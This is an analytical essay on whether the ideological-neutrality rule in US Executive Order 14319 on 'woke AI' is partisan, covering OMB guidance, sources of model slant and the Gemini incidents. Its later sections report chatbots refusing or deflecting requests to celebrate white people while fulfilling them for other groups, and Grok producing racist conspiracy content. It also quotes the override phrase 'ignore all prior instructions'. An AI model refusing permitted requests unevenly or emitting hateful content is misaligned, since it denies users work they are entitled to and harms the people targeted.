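# Is the neutrality standard in the US "woke AI" order itself partisan?

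## What does the order require, and what would make it partisan?

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models (LLMs) whose developers have followed two principles, one on truthfulness and one on ideological neutrality. LLMs are the programs that chatbots such as ChatGPT use to generate text in reply to a user's request, or prompt. "Woke" once meant alert to racial injustice, but in American politics it is now mostly a conservative term for progressive ideas about race, sex and gender. The only ideology Trump names in the order as a threat to reliable models is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which refers to policies and ideas for widening representation and reducing group disadvantage.

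According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, two White House AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, designed the order. On the day of the signing, the White House also released a general AI policy plan recommending that agencies contract only with developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias".

The order binds federal buyers: executive and military departments, independent establishments in the executive branch, and corporations that the government wholly owns. Companies may still sell any model to other customers. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump writes that government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The order is still likely to influence that marketplace. The *International AI Safety Report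 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That gives developers good reason to sell the government the same underlying model that they sell to the public.

### The two principles

The truth-seeking principle, in Section 3(a), is the less disputed one. Models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable evidence is incomplete or conflicting.

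The neutrality principle, in Section 3(b), requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids them to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, with an exception for judgments that the user prompts or that are "readily accessible to the end user".

The first sentence applies to the model and the second to its developers. The words "such as DEI" appear only in the first, while "intentionally" and the exception appear only in the second. The exception plainly covers a user who asks for a speech in favour of affirmative action and gets one. It may cover much more, because Section 4 requires the government to let vendors meet the transparency part of the principle by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results. On that reading,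 a developer could comply with the second sentence if it disclosed its model's slant, but not if it hid it. It is unclear whether a model with a disclosed slant would also comply with the first sentence.

Section 2 contains definitions of "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system". It has none for "neutral", "partisan", "ideological" or "DEI".

### The purpose section

The nearest thing to a definition of DEI is in Section 1, the purpose section, where Trump gives his reasons. He calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies that can distort a model's output, and writes that it "poses an existential threat to reliable AI". In the context of AI, on his account, DEI includes:

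- the suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex;
- the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in what a model produces;
- the incorporation of concepts "like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism";
- discrimination on the basis of race or sex.

Critical race theory, one of the concepts listed in the order, is a school of legal scholarship that treats racism as built into law and institutions, not only as individual prejudice. Unconscious bias is prejudice that people are unaware of holding, and intersectionality is the idea that disadvantages of race, sex and class compound one another. Transgender people mostly reject the word "transgenderism", and the order contains no definition of it. The list includes both acts that hardly anyone would defend, such as falsifying facts, and ideas that scholars and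 voters argue about.

Trump supports the purpose section's description of DEI with three incidents. In the best known, an image generator changed the race of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The section imposes no duties, but it is the order's only guidance for an official who has to decide what "DEI" means in Section 3(b).

The administration presented the order as part of a larger campaign. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) groups it with earlier actions against DEI in federal hiring, contracting, aviation, the military and the diplomatic service.

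### From principle to contract

Section 4 sets out how the two principles become terms in vendors' contracts. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, 120 days to write guidance. The guidance had to account for technical limitations, give vendors latitude in how they comply, and make appropriate exceptions for national security systems. It also had to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which developers guard as trade secrets. OMB's director issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025, about three weeks late.

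From then on, every new federal contract for a language model had to include a term requiring compliance with both principles. Agencies also had to revise existing contracts where practicable and, within 90 days, adopt procedures for checking the models they buy.

If an agency concludes that a model breaches the contract, the vendor first gets "a reasonable period to cure" the fault. If the vendor doesn't fix it and the agency terminates the contract, the vendor must pay the decommissioning costs. The order doesn't specify how long the period to cure lasts or define decommissioning costs. The term ordinarily means the expense of taking the model out of service, which could be large if the agency has built the model into many of its systems. Agencies have since set some figures. The Pentagon gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output, according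 to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, caps a vendor's liability for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order's value, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

The order is still being applied. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 that makes compliance mandatory.

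The agency that buys a model is the first to judge whether its answers are neutral. Section 5 contains the usual disclaimer that the order creates no right anyone can enforce against the government, so a citizen who thinks an agency has bought a slanted model cannot sue under the order to have it removed.

### How a language model comes to have a manner of answering

The ban on "encoding" judgments assumes that somebody put them in the model. Whether anyone did depends on how developers build models, which they do in stages.

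Developers first collect an immense amount of text, largely from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. During pre-training, the model learns the patterns in that text. The resulting base model can continue a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into something a person can use. Developers train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. The rewards often reflect the preferences of human raters, but they can also reflect a written ideal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it rewards responses that come closer to a set of written character traits. One of these traits is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

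The system prompt comes last. It is a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's first message, and a developer or customer can change it in minutes without retraining the model. Anthropic reports that its system prompt affects Claude's political answers substantially but not reliably. Many products also have filters that block certain requests or replies.

Suppose a user asks whether rent control works. A base model will tend to answer as its training text does, so if most of that text favours rent control, the model's answer most likely will too. If raters then reward answers that set out both sides, the model will do that more often. If a customer adds the instruction "give the landlord's case first", the model will usually follow it. The user cannot tell from the answer which of these stages shaped it.

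Researchers have trouble telling as well. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three open model families and used other language models to sort the documents by political leaning. Most documents were not political. Among those that were, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.29. The researchers then asked the models about 239 policy statements from European voting guides. Across eight policy areas, the positions in the text and in the answers correlated at 0.88 on average, and most of the base models already leaned the same way as the finished ones. This suggests that models inherit a slant from what people have written, but the evidence is correlational, and the team had data for every stage of training from only one family.

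Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different kind of slant. They tested the base and post-trained versions of seven small open models by making them choose which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, the models of six of the seven laboratories had moved in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country. In the starkest case, Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, the base version showed no significant preference for or against China, but the post-trained version favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to 1.

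The two results conflict less than they seem to. One concerns domestic policy and the other rivalry between countries. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have leanings that their forced-choice test doesn't reveal, and Ceron and colleagues found that post-training data contained less politics than the pre-training text but was more lopsided. Both stages probably contribute to a model's leanings, in proportions that vary with the topic and the model.

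The order contains no rule for when a slant counts as intentional. A system prompt that tells a model to favour one party is intentional encoding on any reading. A slant the model picks up from internet text, which no one chose and perhaps no one noticed, is hard to call intentional. Most real cases lie between these. A company might choose its raters but not their conclusions, measure an inherited slant and leave it alone, or correct the slant, which is itself a deliberate choice about how the model should treat politics. Under OMB's guidance, agencies may ask vendors about every stage, from pre-training to filters.

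### Four ways a rule can be partisan

People who argue over whether the order is partisan often apply different tests. There are at least four, and an invented town council can illustrate them.

A rule can be partisan in its wording, as when a council bans lawn signs for the Farmers' Party by name. It can be partisan in its justification, as when the council cuts the evening bus to a village and records in its minutes that it did so because the village votes for a rival party. It can be partisan in its effects, as when the council bans loudspeakers in the market square so that hospital patients can sleep, but only one party campaigns with loudspeakers. It can also be partisan in its application, as when the council forbids "disruptive" rallies and its clerks judge one party's rallies disruptive but allow equally noisy ones by its rival.

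A rule can easily fail one of these tests and pass others. The loudspeaker ban has even-handed wording and a decent reason but still burdens one side. The new bus timetable mentions no party, and only the council's minutes show the partisan motive. The rule on rallies is neutral as written, and replacing the clerks might fix it without any change to the wording. The ban on Farmers' Party signs would fail on wording even if no one ever enforced it, though it would then do little harm. Effects are the most contestable of the four, since almost any rule falls a little harder on one party's supporters, and an uneven result alone is weak evidence of whether the rule was fair.

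A US judge has drawn a similar line between an order's text and its enforcement. On 14 October 2026 Judge Adam Abelson, of the federal trial court in Maryland, declined to block a different Trump order, which makes federal contractors promise not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities". According to National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring ‘Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities’*, he thought the challenge to the wording was unlikely to succeed because the order defines the phrase as disparate treatment by race or ethnicity, which the law already forbids. He said the phrase might well have failed without that definition, and he left open a later challenge if officials enforced the order against lawful speech. He was considering whether the order was constitutional, though, and a lawful rule can still be partisan.

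For Executive Order 14319, the wording test depends on the phrase "such as DEI" in Section 3(b). The justification test covers the purpose section and what officials said about the order, including Trump's remark at the signing that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Judging the order's effects requires knowing which way models lean and relative to what baseline. Application depends on how contracting officers use undefined terms, and a future president could use the same sentence against a different set of ideas. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, raised a concern about application on the day of the signing, warning that the administration could "weaponize" such a vague standard.

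Sacks told reporters that among ideological biases "really DEI is the main one", a remark that both critics and defenders of the order can cite. Critics claim that the order turns a neutrality rule into a political viewpoint by naming one side's ideas as its example of distortion. Defenders claim that the rule forbids only conclusions that developers build in, whatever their politics, and that DEI is just the leading example.

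## Does naming diversity, equity and inclusion write a viewpoint into the rule?

The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A neutral rule about ideology treats rival ideologies alike.
2. The order names only left-wing ideas as ideologies that distort models.
3. A rule that names one side's ideas as distortions, and none of the other side's, does not treat the two sides alike.
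4. Therefore the order's rule is not neutral.

The order's text supports the second premise. DEI is the only ideology the order names, and conservatives mostly oppose the concepts it lists under DEI. The third premise is easier to dispute, because a rule can mention one side in an example and still apply to both.

In the week the order was signed, Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argued that it is not neutral because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones (Oremus, 2025, *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*). Jain suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke", and said this is "inherently a point of view".

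Other critics focus more on motive. According to the Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), the restrictions "feign a commitment to truth and impartiality" while pushing companies towards the administration's beliefs, including that transgender people should not be recognized and that climate change is not real. The order does not mention climate, so that part of the criticism relies on what the administration has said and done elsewhere.

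Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) focuses on the undefined terms, which leave developers to guess what Trump would consider woke. It gives the example of Andrew Bailey, Missouri's attorney general, who wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta alleging bias because their chatbots had ranked Trump last of five recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey complained that the answers seemed to "disregard objective historical facts", but a ranking of presidents is a judgment, even if facts inform it. Although Bailey was a state official and the federal order gave him no powers, his letters show how easily an official can mistake an unwelcome opinion for a factual error.

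The most ambitious version of this argument comes from CDT, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups. In April 2026, they commented on a draft contract clause that repeats the first sentence of the neutrality principle almost word for word. They argued that the provisions contradict themselves by demanding unbiased AI while "enumerating specific viewpoints as disfavored", so no company could comply with both requirements (EFF 2026).

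This claim of contradiction is too strong, because a company can meet both demands by building in no ideology at all, DEI included. The demands conflict only if "DEI" covers some things that are true, since a vendor might then have to choose between an accurate answer and one free of DEI. Whether the term covers such things depends on the list in the purpose section.

### Conduct and concepts in the purpose section

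Three of the four entries in Trump's list describe conduct. The first, "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", is wrong whoever does it. It covers both a model that hides a real difference in crime rates between racial groups and a model that invents one. The entry is even-handed, but the DEI heading above it fits only half the cases, because nobody would describe a model that made up statistics to disparage Black people as suffering from DEI.

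Discrimination by race or sex is similar. In one of the three incidents the order cites, a model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for people of other races. The fault would be the same if the races were swapped.

The entry on "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" is less clear-cut. Its best-known case is the altered historical figures produced by Google's image generator Gemini. A request for a picture of the Founding Fathers has a historically correct answer. Oremus reports that Google apologized and called the images an inadvertent result of trying to appeal to users around the world. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Smith (2026), who opposes the administration's AI policy, also calls Google's attempt "a bad intervention".

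A request for a picture of a nurse has no single correct answer, so developers have to choose some mix of people. Smith and her collaborators found that image generators put women in caretaking roles, and men in technical and manual ones, more often than real-world statistics warrant. A developer who adjusted a generator to match the statistics would make its output more accurate, but would also be manipulating sexual representation in the plain sense of the words. The entry is neutral if "manipulation" means moving away from the facts, but if it means any deliberate adjustment, the entry protects whatever pattern was in the training data.

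The remaining entry is "incorporation of concepts", which lists five examples. A model can fall under this entry without stating anything false, as long as it incorporates such a concept. "Incorporates" could mean that the model explains the concept, relies on it or endorses it.

Some of these ideas involve empirical claims that researchers test. For instance, psychologists often study unconscious bias by timing how quickly people pair faces with pleasant or unpleasant words, and they disagree about how well the scores predict behaviour. An honest answer about unconscious bias would include both the findings and the disagreement.

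The concept of systemic racism includes the claim that an institution can disadvantage a racial group without anyone in it intending to. Smith describes research on an algorithm that hospitals across the United States used to allocate care. It assigned Black patients half as much care as equally sick white patients because it predicted the cost of treatment rather than illness, and the health system spends less on Black patients. When researchers stopped using cost as a stand-in for need, the model's racial bias disappeared. People can disagree about whether to call this "racism", since the word carries a moral judgment, but the unequal allocation is an empirical finding.

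Intersectionality has a testable part too. It implies, for instance, that the disadvantage Black women face in hiring may differ from the sum of the disadvantages faced by Black men and white women. Researchers can look for this in employment data and might find it in one industry but not in another. Intersectionality is also a recommendation about which groups to study, and data cannot refute that part.

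Critical race theory is too broad to test as a whole. Its scholars make historical claims, which evidence can support or undermine, but they also interpret the law and propose reforms. "Transgenderism", which the order does not define, is even harder to categorize. It could mean the existence of transgender people, which is a fact; claims about the effects of medical treatment, which researchers study and dispute; or the view that gender identity should decide how institutions classify people, which is a moral and political question.

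The list mixes misconduct with research hypotheses and political positions, and Trump calls all of it a threat to reliable AI. The charge of contradiction has some force here. Suppose a federal health analyst asks a model why an algorithm gave Black patients less care than equally sick white patients. A truthful answer would describe a disadvantage that the system produced without anyone intending it, which is most of what "systemic racism" means.

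Defenders reply, with good reason, that the purpose section imposes no duties. The binding words in Section 3(b) are narrower and require that models not "manipulate responses in favor of" a dogma. Explaining a concept or reporting a study is not manipulation on any ordinary reading, so a model could answer the analyst fully without breaching that requirement. Jain's claim that the order rules out left-leaning viewpoints therefore overstates the binding text. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a nonpartisan think tank, told Oremus that he disliked the order's "styling" but found "the actual text" to be "pretty reasonable". Neil Chilson of the right-leaning Abundance Institute, who had feared an overly prescriptive order, decided after reading it that his worries were "overblown".

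### The reply that DEI is only an example

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who defends most of the order in Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, says it has a "split personality": a culture-war preamble followed by a conventional policy document that mostly ignores it. The exception is the phrase "such as DEI" in Section 3(b), which makes the rule harder to separate from the rhetoric.

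The phrase can be defended on grammatical grounds, because "such as" introduces an example, not a limit. A model that manipulated answers in favour of a right-wing dogma would breach the same sentence. The White House fact sheet similarly refers to "ideologies like" DEI. This reading is correct, so the order's wording does not permit right-wing manipulation.

An example still affects how people apply a rule, particularly when nobody has defined the general term. If the town council in the earlier example now banned "misleading signs, such as those of the Farmers' Party", the ban would cover every party's misleading signs. But a clerk with no definition of "misleading" would look first at the Farmers' Party, and would judge other signs partly by how much they resembled its signs. Courts reason similarly when they interpret a general phrase in light of the examples beside it. A contracting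 officer looking for "ideological dogmas" has diversity, equity and inclusion as the only example to go by.

WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* has already misread the example as a definition. It reported that the order "defines" partisan bias as DEI, critical race theory and "transgenderism". An official could easily make the same mistake.

The drafters' statements also weaken the defence. Sacks called DEI "the main one" among ideological biases. WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* reports that he also said that when colleagues asked him how to define "woke", "there's only one person to call: Chris Rufo". Rufo is a conservative activist best known for his campaigns against critical race theory and DEI. His involvement does not change what the words mean, but it makes it hard to believe that the drafters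 chose DEI as just one of many possible examples.

Sacks's phrase "the main one" may simply mean that DEI is the most common distortion in AI models. A health inspector's leaflet could likewise warn of "pests such as rats" without prejudice, because rats are the most common pest. This defence works only if models do lean that way more often, which would have to be measured, and if people broadly agree that the thing named is a defect, as they do with rats. People do agree about falsified history, but not about systemic racism or gender identity.

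The choice of incidents makes the defence harder to sustain. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok to put "truth-seeking" ahead of political correctness. Oremus recounts that Grok went on to produce racist and antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "mecha-Hitler". This happened before the order, followed from a developer's deliberate instruction, and was at least as serious as the Gemini images. Trump could have cited it as well without changing the rule. All three incidents he did cite involve models being too progressive, and Rozenshtein finds the omission of Grok conspicuous.

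If "such as DEI" is only an example, a future president could delete just those words without changing any vendor's duties. Rozenshtein, who thinks the neutrality principle is a reasonable goal, calls the reference "gratuitous" and takes it as evidence of the administration's "own ideological preoccupations". Defenders who say the phrase adds nothing to the rule have to explain why it is there. An example can help readers understand an unfamiliar term, but this one clarifies very little because the order does not define "DEI" outside its purpose section.

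### The administration's own positions on sex, climate and bias

Officials can also look to the administration's other policies to see what counts as ideology. On his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14168, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth* (2025). It declares that there are two sexes, that they are "not changeable", and that they rest on "fundamental and incontrovertible reality". It defines "gender ideology" as, among other things, a doctrine permitting the "false claim" that males can become women, and it prohibits using federal funds to promote that ideology.

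The AI order does not mention Executive Order 14168, but both use the word "sex". Executive Order 14168 defines it as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female", and its definitions apply to all executive branch interpretation of "Federal law and administration policy". A federal official therefore has grounds to use that definition when reading the AI order's purpose section, which condemns the distortion of "factual information about race or sex". The official might then judge that a model distorts a fact when it tells a user that a transgender woman is a woman, and that a model giving the opposite answer is merely accurate.

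Executive Order 14168 distinguishes the sexes by the size of the reproductive cells they produce, as biologists commonly do, so its supporters would be partly right to answer that its definitions are biology. But Trump goes beyond biology when he writes that gender identity "does not provide a meaningful basis for identification", which is a view about how society should classify people. That view also fits poorly with the truth-seeking principle, under which a model must acknowledge uncertainty. To answer a question about intersex conditions, in which a person's physical traits do not fit the usual male or female pattern, a model would have to describe facts that the definitions leave out.

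Another comparison is with the White House's general AI policy plan. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems. Brookings quotes the plan's instruction to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

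Climate change has nothing to do with DEI, but the American left tends to raise both, along with misinformation, and the right tends to distrust the people who do. The passage of the plan that Brookings quotes contains no matching instruction to remove a topic that the right cares about. Still, deleting a word from a risk guide is much milder than telling models to deny something, and there may have been little to delete. According to R Street's *Trump’s Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, the terms "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the framework. If so, the instruction is better evidence of the administration's preoccupations than of any change in how companies build models.

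Smith argues more broadly that the administration treats reducing bias as ideology and its own outlook as neutral. Her best evidence is a December 2025 post in which Sacks called state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" a form of "ideological meddling". She wrongly attributes the phrase "leftist woke agenda" to the order, but the Sacks post does support her argument. People disagree about whether an algorithm discriminates when it applies the same formula to everyone and one group still does worse. Sacks called only one side of that disagreement ideological, though both sides rely on a view of what fairness requires.

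### A substitution test

A simple way to check whether a rule is partisan is to keep its structure and reverse its politics. Suppose a Democratic president ordered that models be neutral tools that do not manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as social conservatism". The order's purpose section would say that social conservatism includes suppressing facts about contraception, discriminating against gay people, and incorporating concepts like parental rights, traditional marriage, meritocracy and colour-blindness.

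Conservatives would probably object, and with reason. Suppressing facts about contraception is indefensible, but parental rights is a considered position that millions of people hold. Telling them that "such as" only introduces an example would not reassure them, because they would expect that administration's officials to look for conservative answers and find them. The actual clause has the same structure as the reversed one, so if the reversed clause is not neutral, the actual clause is not neutral either.

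The result depends on which ideology is substituted. If the clause named white supremacy, few people in either party would object, although it would still single out one ideology. Such a clause seems neutral when hardly anyone in mainstream politics defends what it names. A supporter of the order could say that DEI belongs in the same category because they see it as racial discrimination under a kinder name. They may sincerely believe that, and the description may fit some DEI programmes. But the clause's neutrality would then depend on a judgment about DEI that one side of American politics accepts and the other rejects.

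A defender can also object that the reversed example is artificial. Trump could point to an actual incident with Gemini, while no developer has had a similar failure from building parental rights into a chatbot. That is a fair reason to worry more about bias in one direction than in the other. It supports citing the incident and forbidding models from changing historical facts, as Gemini did. It is weaker support for naming a whole family of ideas, since most people who believe in unconscious bias don't want a history lesson to show Vikings as Black.

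Some on the right have run a version of this test. R Street, a free-market think tank that is hostile to "DEI-inspired" regulation, warns that definitions of bias could shift from one administration to the next, "with different parties targeting different types of speech". It thinks letting the government decide what counts as ideological bias sets a dangerous precedent, even if the government uses that power only for contracting. The substitution test suggests that many people's comfort with the wording depends on which side it names. It does not show how much harm the clause does, and a lopsided clause might do little if officials apply it fairly.

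### Whether earlier federal policy was neutral

Supporters of the order can point out that the previous administration also wrote its values into AI policy. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Section 2(d) required AI policies to be consistent with the administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". Biden wrote that AI systems had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities", and he named an earlier order about racial equity and "underserved communities" as one of the steps to build on. R Street also cites the Biden White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which called for "proactive equity assessments" of algorithms.

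The comparison is partly sound. Part of Section 2(d) of Biden's order concerns "unlawful discrimination", and any administration has to enforce the laws against that. But "equity" usually means more than equal treatment under the law. It often means taking account of a group's existing disadvantages, sometimes by treating people differently, and many conservatives reject that as unfair. Requiring AI to serve equity means taking a side in that argument. Anyone who thinks a government should keep contested values out of its AI policy has reason to object to Biden's order as well as Trump's.

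Biden, however, announced equity as a goal and did not present it as neutrality. The policy section of his order also names no conservative idea as a source of distortion. Trump promised at the signing that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "strict impartiality". A president may openly pursue the values he was elected on, and voters can judge him for it. But if he claims to be impartial, he invites people to hold him to a stricter standard.

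Brookings quotes Trump as saying that the Biden order "imposes radical left-wing ideas" on the development of AI. By that reasoning, a president makes AI policy partisan by writing one side's contested ideas into it. Writing in one side's contested hostility to those ideas would seem to have the same effect, which makes Trump's complaint awkward for his defenders.

An earlier bias also doesn't excuse a later one in the opposite direction, because the remedy for bias is neutrality. Trump had already repealed Biden's order before he signed his own, and the repeal removed the tilt that the equity language in Biden's order had given federal AI policy. Defenders can answer that the repeal didn't change the models, which private developers had trained according to their own ideas and which might still lean left. That would be a good reason for a rule against slant. But the rule would have reason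 to name only one side's slant if the other side's were too rare to matter, and Grok's developer had already shown that a model could be pushed to the right.

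## Does the rule reach only conclusions that developers impose?

Defenders of the order have a better argument than the grammatical one about "such as". They say the rule stops developers from settling contested questions in advance and hiding this from users. On their reading, the rule does not target ideas, and a developer who did this for a conservative cause would also breach it.

The argument rests on the two sentences of Section 3(b). The first bans manipulation by models, and the second bans developers from encoding judgments, except those that users request or can readily see.

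### The case for a narrow rule

On this reading, a model may argue for a diversity programme when a federal employee asks it to, and it may explain intersectionality to anyone. A developer would breach the encoding ban only by doing something like secretly instructing the model to end every answer about hiring by recommending diversity targets. A secret instruction to recommend abolishing those targets would also breach the ban.

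In an Associated Press story carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda". Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, said developers need only disclose how they guide a model, which he called "pretty light touch, frankly".

Chilson was disagreeing with Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under Biden, who had said that Trump's order resembles China's approach. Chinese regulators audit models before release and make companies filter out topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Secreto conceded that the American method is softer, but he thought the prospect of losing contracts would push companies to censor themselves. Chilson answered that nothing in the order says companies "have to produce or cannot produce certain types of output". That is true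 of the encoding ban but not of the whole order, since the truth-seeking principle requires truthful answers and the manipulation ban rules out some responses.

Alan Rozenshtein's account of the order's structure gives the defence more support. In *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025), he suspects, without inside information, that the purpose section and the operative sections fit together badly because different people wrote them. He thinks the purpose section was for Trump's political base and that whoever wrote the rest tried to "quarantine" it. His best evidence is that the definitions section omits DEI, which a drafter would have had to define if they wanted to rid federal AI of it. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher, joked that the operative sections amount to "ignore all prior instructions", the phrase people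 type to make a chatbot disregard its system prompt.

If they are right, the list of DEI concepts is not used to apply the rule. The tone of OMB's guidance is consistent with that. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that the guidance reads like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts and that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title.

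Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, also emphasizes the word "intentionally". He takes it to mean that the order covers top-down tuning but not values a model absorbs from its pre-training text.

Sacks has described the problem in similar terms. In Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, he accuses Democratic-led states of trying to make developers add a "DEI layer" to their models. He says the states want to avoid "disparate impact", the legal term for when a practice treats everyone alike but harms one group more. A "layer" is something people add to a model, so he seems to mean imposed conclusions. OMB's guidance also lets agencies ask vendors about any changes they made to comply with the rules of governments other than the federal one, which, read literally, includes US states.

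### What disclosure achieves

Chilson and Rozenshtein both treat disclosure as enough. In the podcast, Rozenshtein says a company that discloses its system prompt to the user is "ideologically neutral" for the order's purposes. On that reading, a company could build an openly socialist or libertarian assistant, publish its system prompt and sell the assistant to the government.

Under Section 4, disclosure meets only the requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments". A developer that discloses its judgments can still violate the ban on manipulation.

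It also matters who receives the disclosure. The exception covers judgments that are readily accessible to the end user, who in a federal agency is the employee typing the question. Under OMB's guidance, vendors mostly send documents to the agency. Vought requires agencies to request at least:

- an acceptable use policy, which says what customers may do with the model;
- model, system or data cards, which summarise training, known risks and test scores;
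- tutorials and guides for users;
- a way for users to send complaints to the vendor.

System prompts are on a longer list that agencies may use if they want more than the minimum. A vendor could therefore meet that minimum without showing its system prompt to the agency, let alone to the employee.

Vought also tells agencies to obtain enough information "to determine whether that LLM complies", so the documents are evidence for a decision that the agency still has to make. A vendor that candidly describes its model's slant might give the agency a reason to reject the model, which is far from the light touch that Chilson describes.

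Even a full system prompt would reveal only part of what shapes an answer, because it doesn't describe tendencies the model picked up in training. Evaluations, which the order lists among the documents a vendor can disclose, might reveal those tendencies, but they don't show whether anyone intended them.

### Gemini's popes and Founding Fathers

The three incidents in the purpose section are a good test of the defence because Trump chose them to show what the rule is for. He doesn't name any models, but the February 2024 version of Google's Gemini fits all three descriptions.

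Google stopped Gemini's image feature from generating people about three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024) gives the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Engineers had tuned the feature to show a range of people when users asked for football players or someone walking a dog, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google also said that it had overcompensated for a technology that tended to favour lighter-skinned people without correction, according to the Associated Press story in The Star.

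Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, disagreed. He called the result "100% intentional" and said that Google had in effect written a rule that "Everybody has to be Black". Rozenshtein instead blames a clumsy standing instruction to make every picture diverse.

All three agree that somebody at Google deliberately told the system to vary the people in its pictures, but they disagree about whether anybody wanted false history. On Google's account, nobody decided that George Washington should be Black, so the false history was an accident and the encoding ban would not cover it. The preference for variety was deliberate, but an official would still have to decide whether it was *ideological*. The words "such as DEI" make that decision much easier, because without them the official would have to explain why it is partisan to vary the people shown walking a dog.

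Yet an official wouldn't need the neutrality principle to deal with what was wrong with the pictures. They were historically false, and the truth-seeking principle already requires models to prioritize historical accuracy. The DEI example only extends suspicion to the ordinary pictures, about which Google had a reasonable case.

This episode did more than any other to inspire the order, but the mandatory rule may well not cover it. According to Raghavan, Google built the feature on Imagen 2, an image model. The order defines an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses", and OMB lets agencies decide whether to apply the requirements to other kinds of model. An official could still argue that the chatbot passing requests to Imagen 2 is an LLM.

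### The refusal to celebrate white people

For Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, reporters asked Gemini for images celebrating the diversity and achievements of different racial groups. It complied for Black, Native American and Asian people, but its reply for white people was that it was "hesitant" because the media had historically favoured them and focusing on them risked "perpetuating that imbalance".

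The same reporters compared four chatbots in Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence*. Microsoft's Copilot produced such images for every group except white people, calling that request "too vague". ChatGPT offered a picture of planets, books and a DNA helix, with no people in it. Meta AI handled the image requests evenly, but it refused to name significant white people in American history, though it named people from the other groups. When the reporters asked Gemini for the achievements of white people, half of the figures it listed were not white, including Nelson Mandela and Mahatma Gandhi.

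Raghavan says that Google did not want Gemini to refuse images of any group, and that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended". The comparison makes this more believable, because if chatbots from four companies showed related faults, the cause was most likely something the companies had in common, such as similar training text or raters who rewarded caution about race. But the reporters used only five kinds of request, and chatbot answers vary from one attempt to the next.

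If Google is telling the truth, the encoding ban would probably not cover this episode, because no one intended the unequal treatment. The manipulation ban would cover it more easily. An official could detect the fault by testing prompt pairs, a method OMB's guidance mentions, which means sending the same request twice with one detail changed. A model that celebrates one race but refuses to celebrate another fails the test, and so would a model that refused only to celebrate Black people. The official doesn't need a theory of DEI to judge this.

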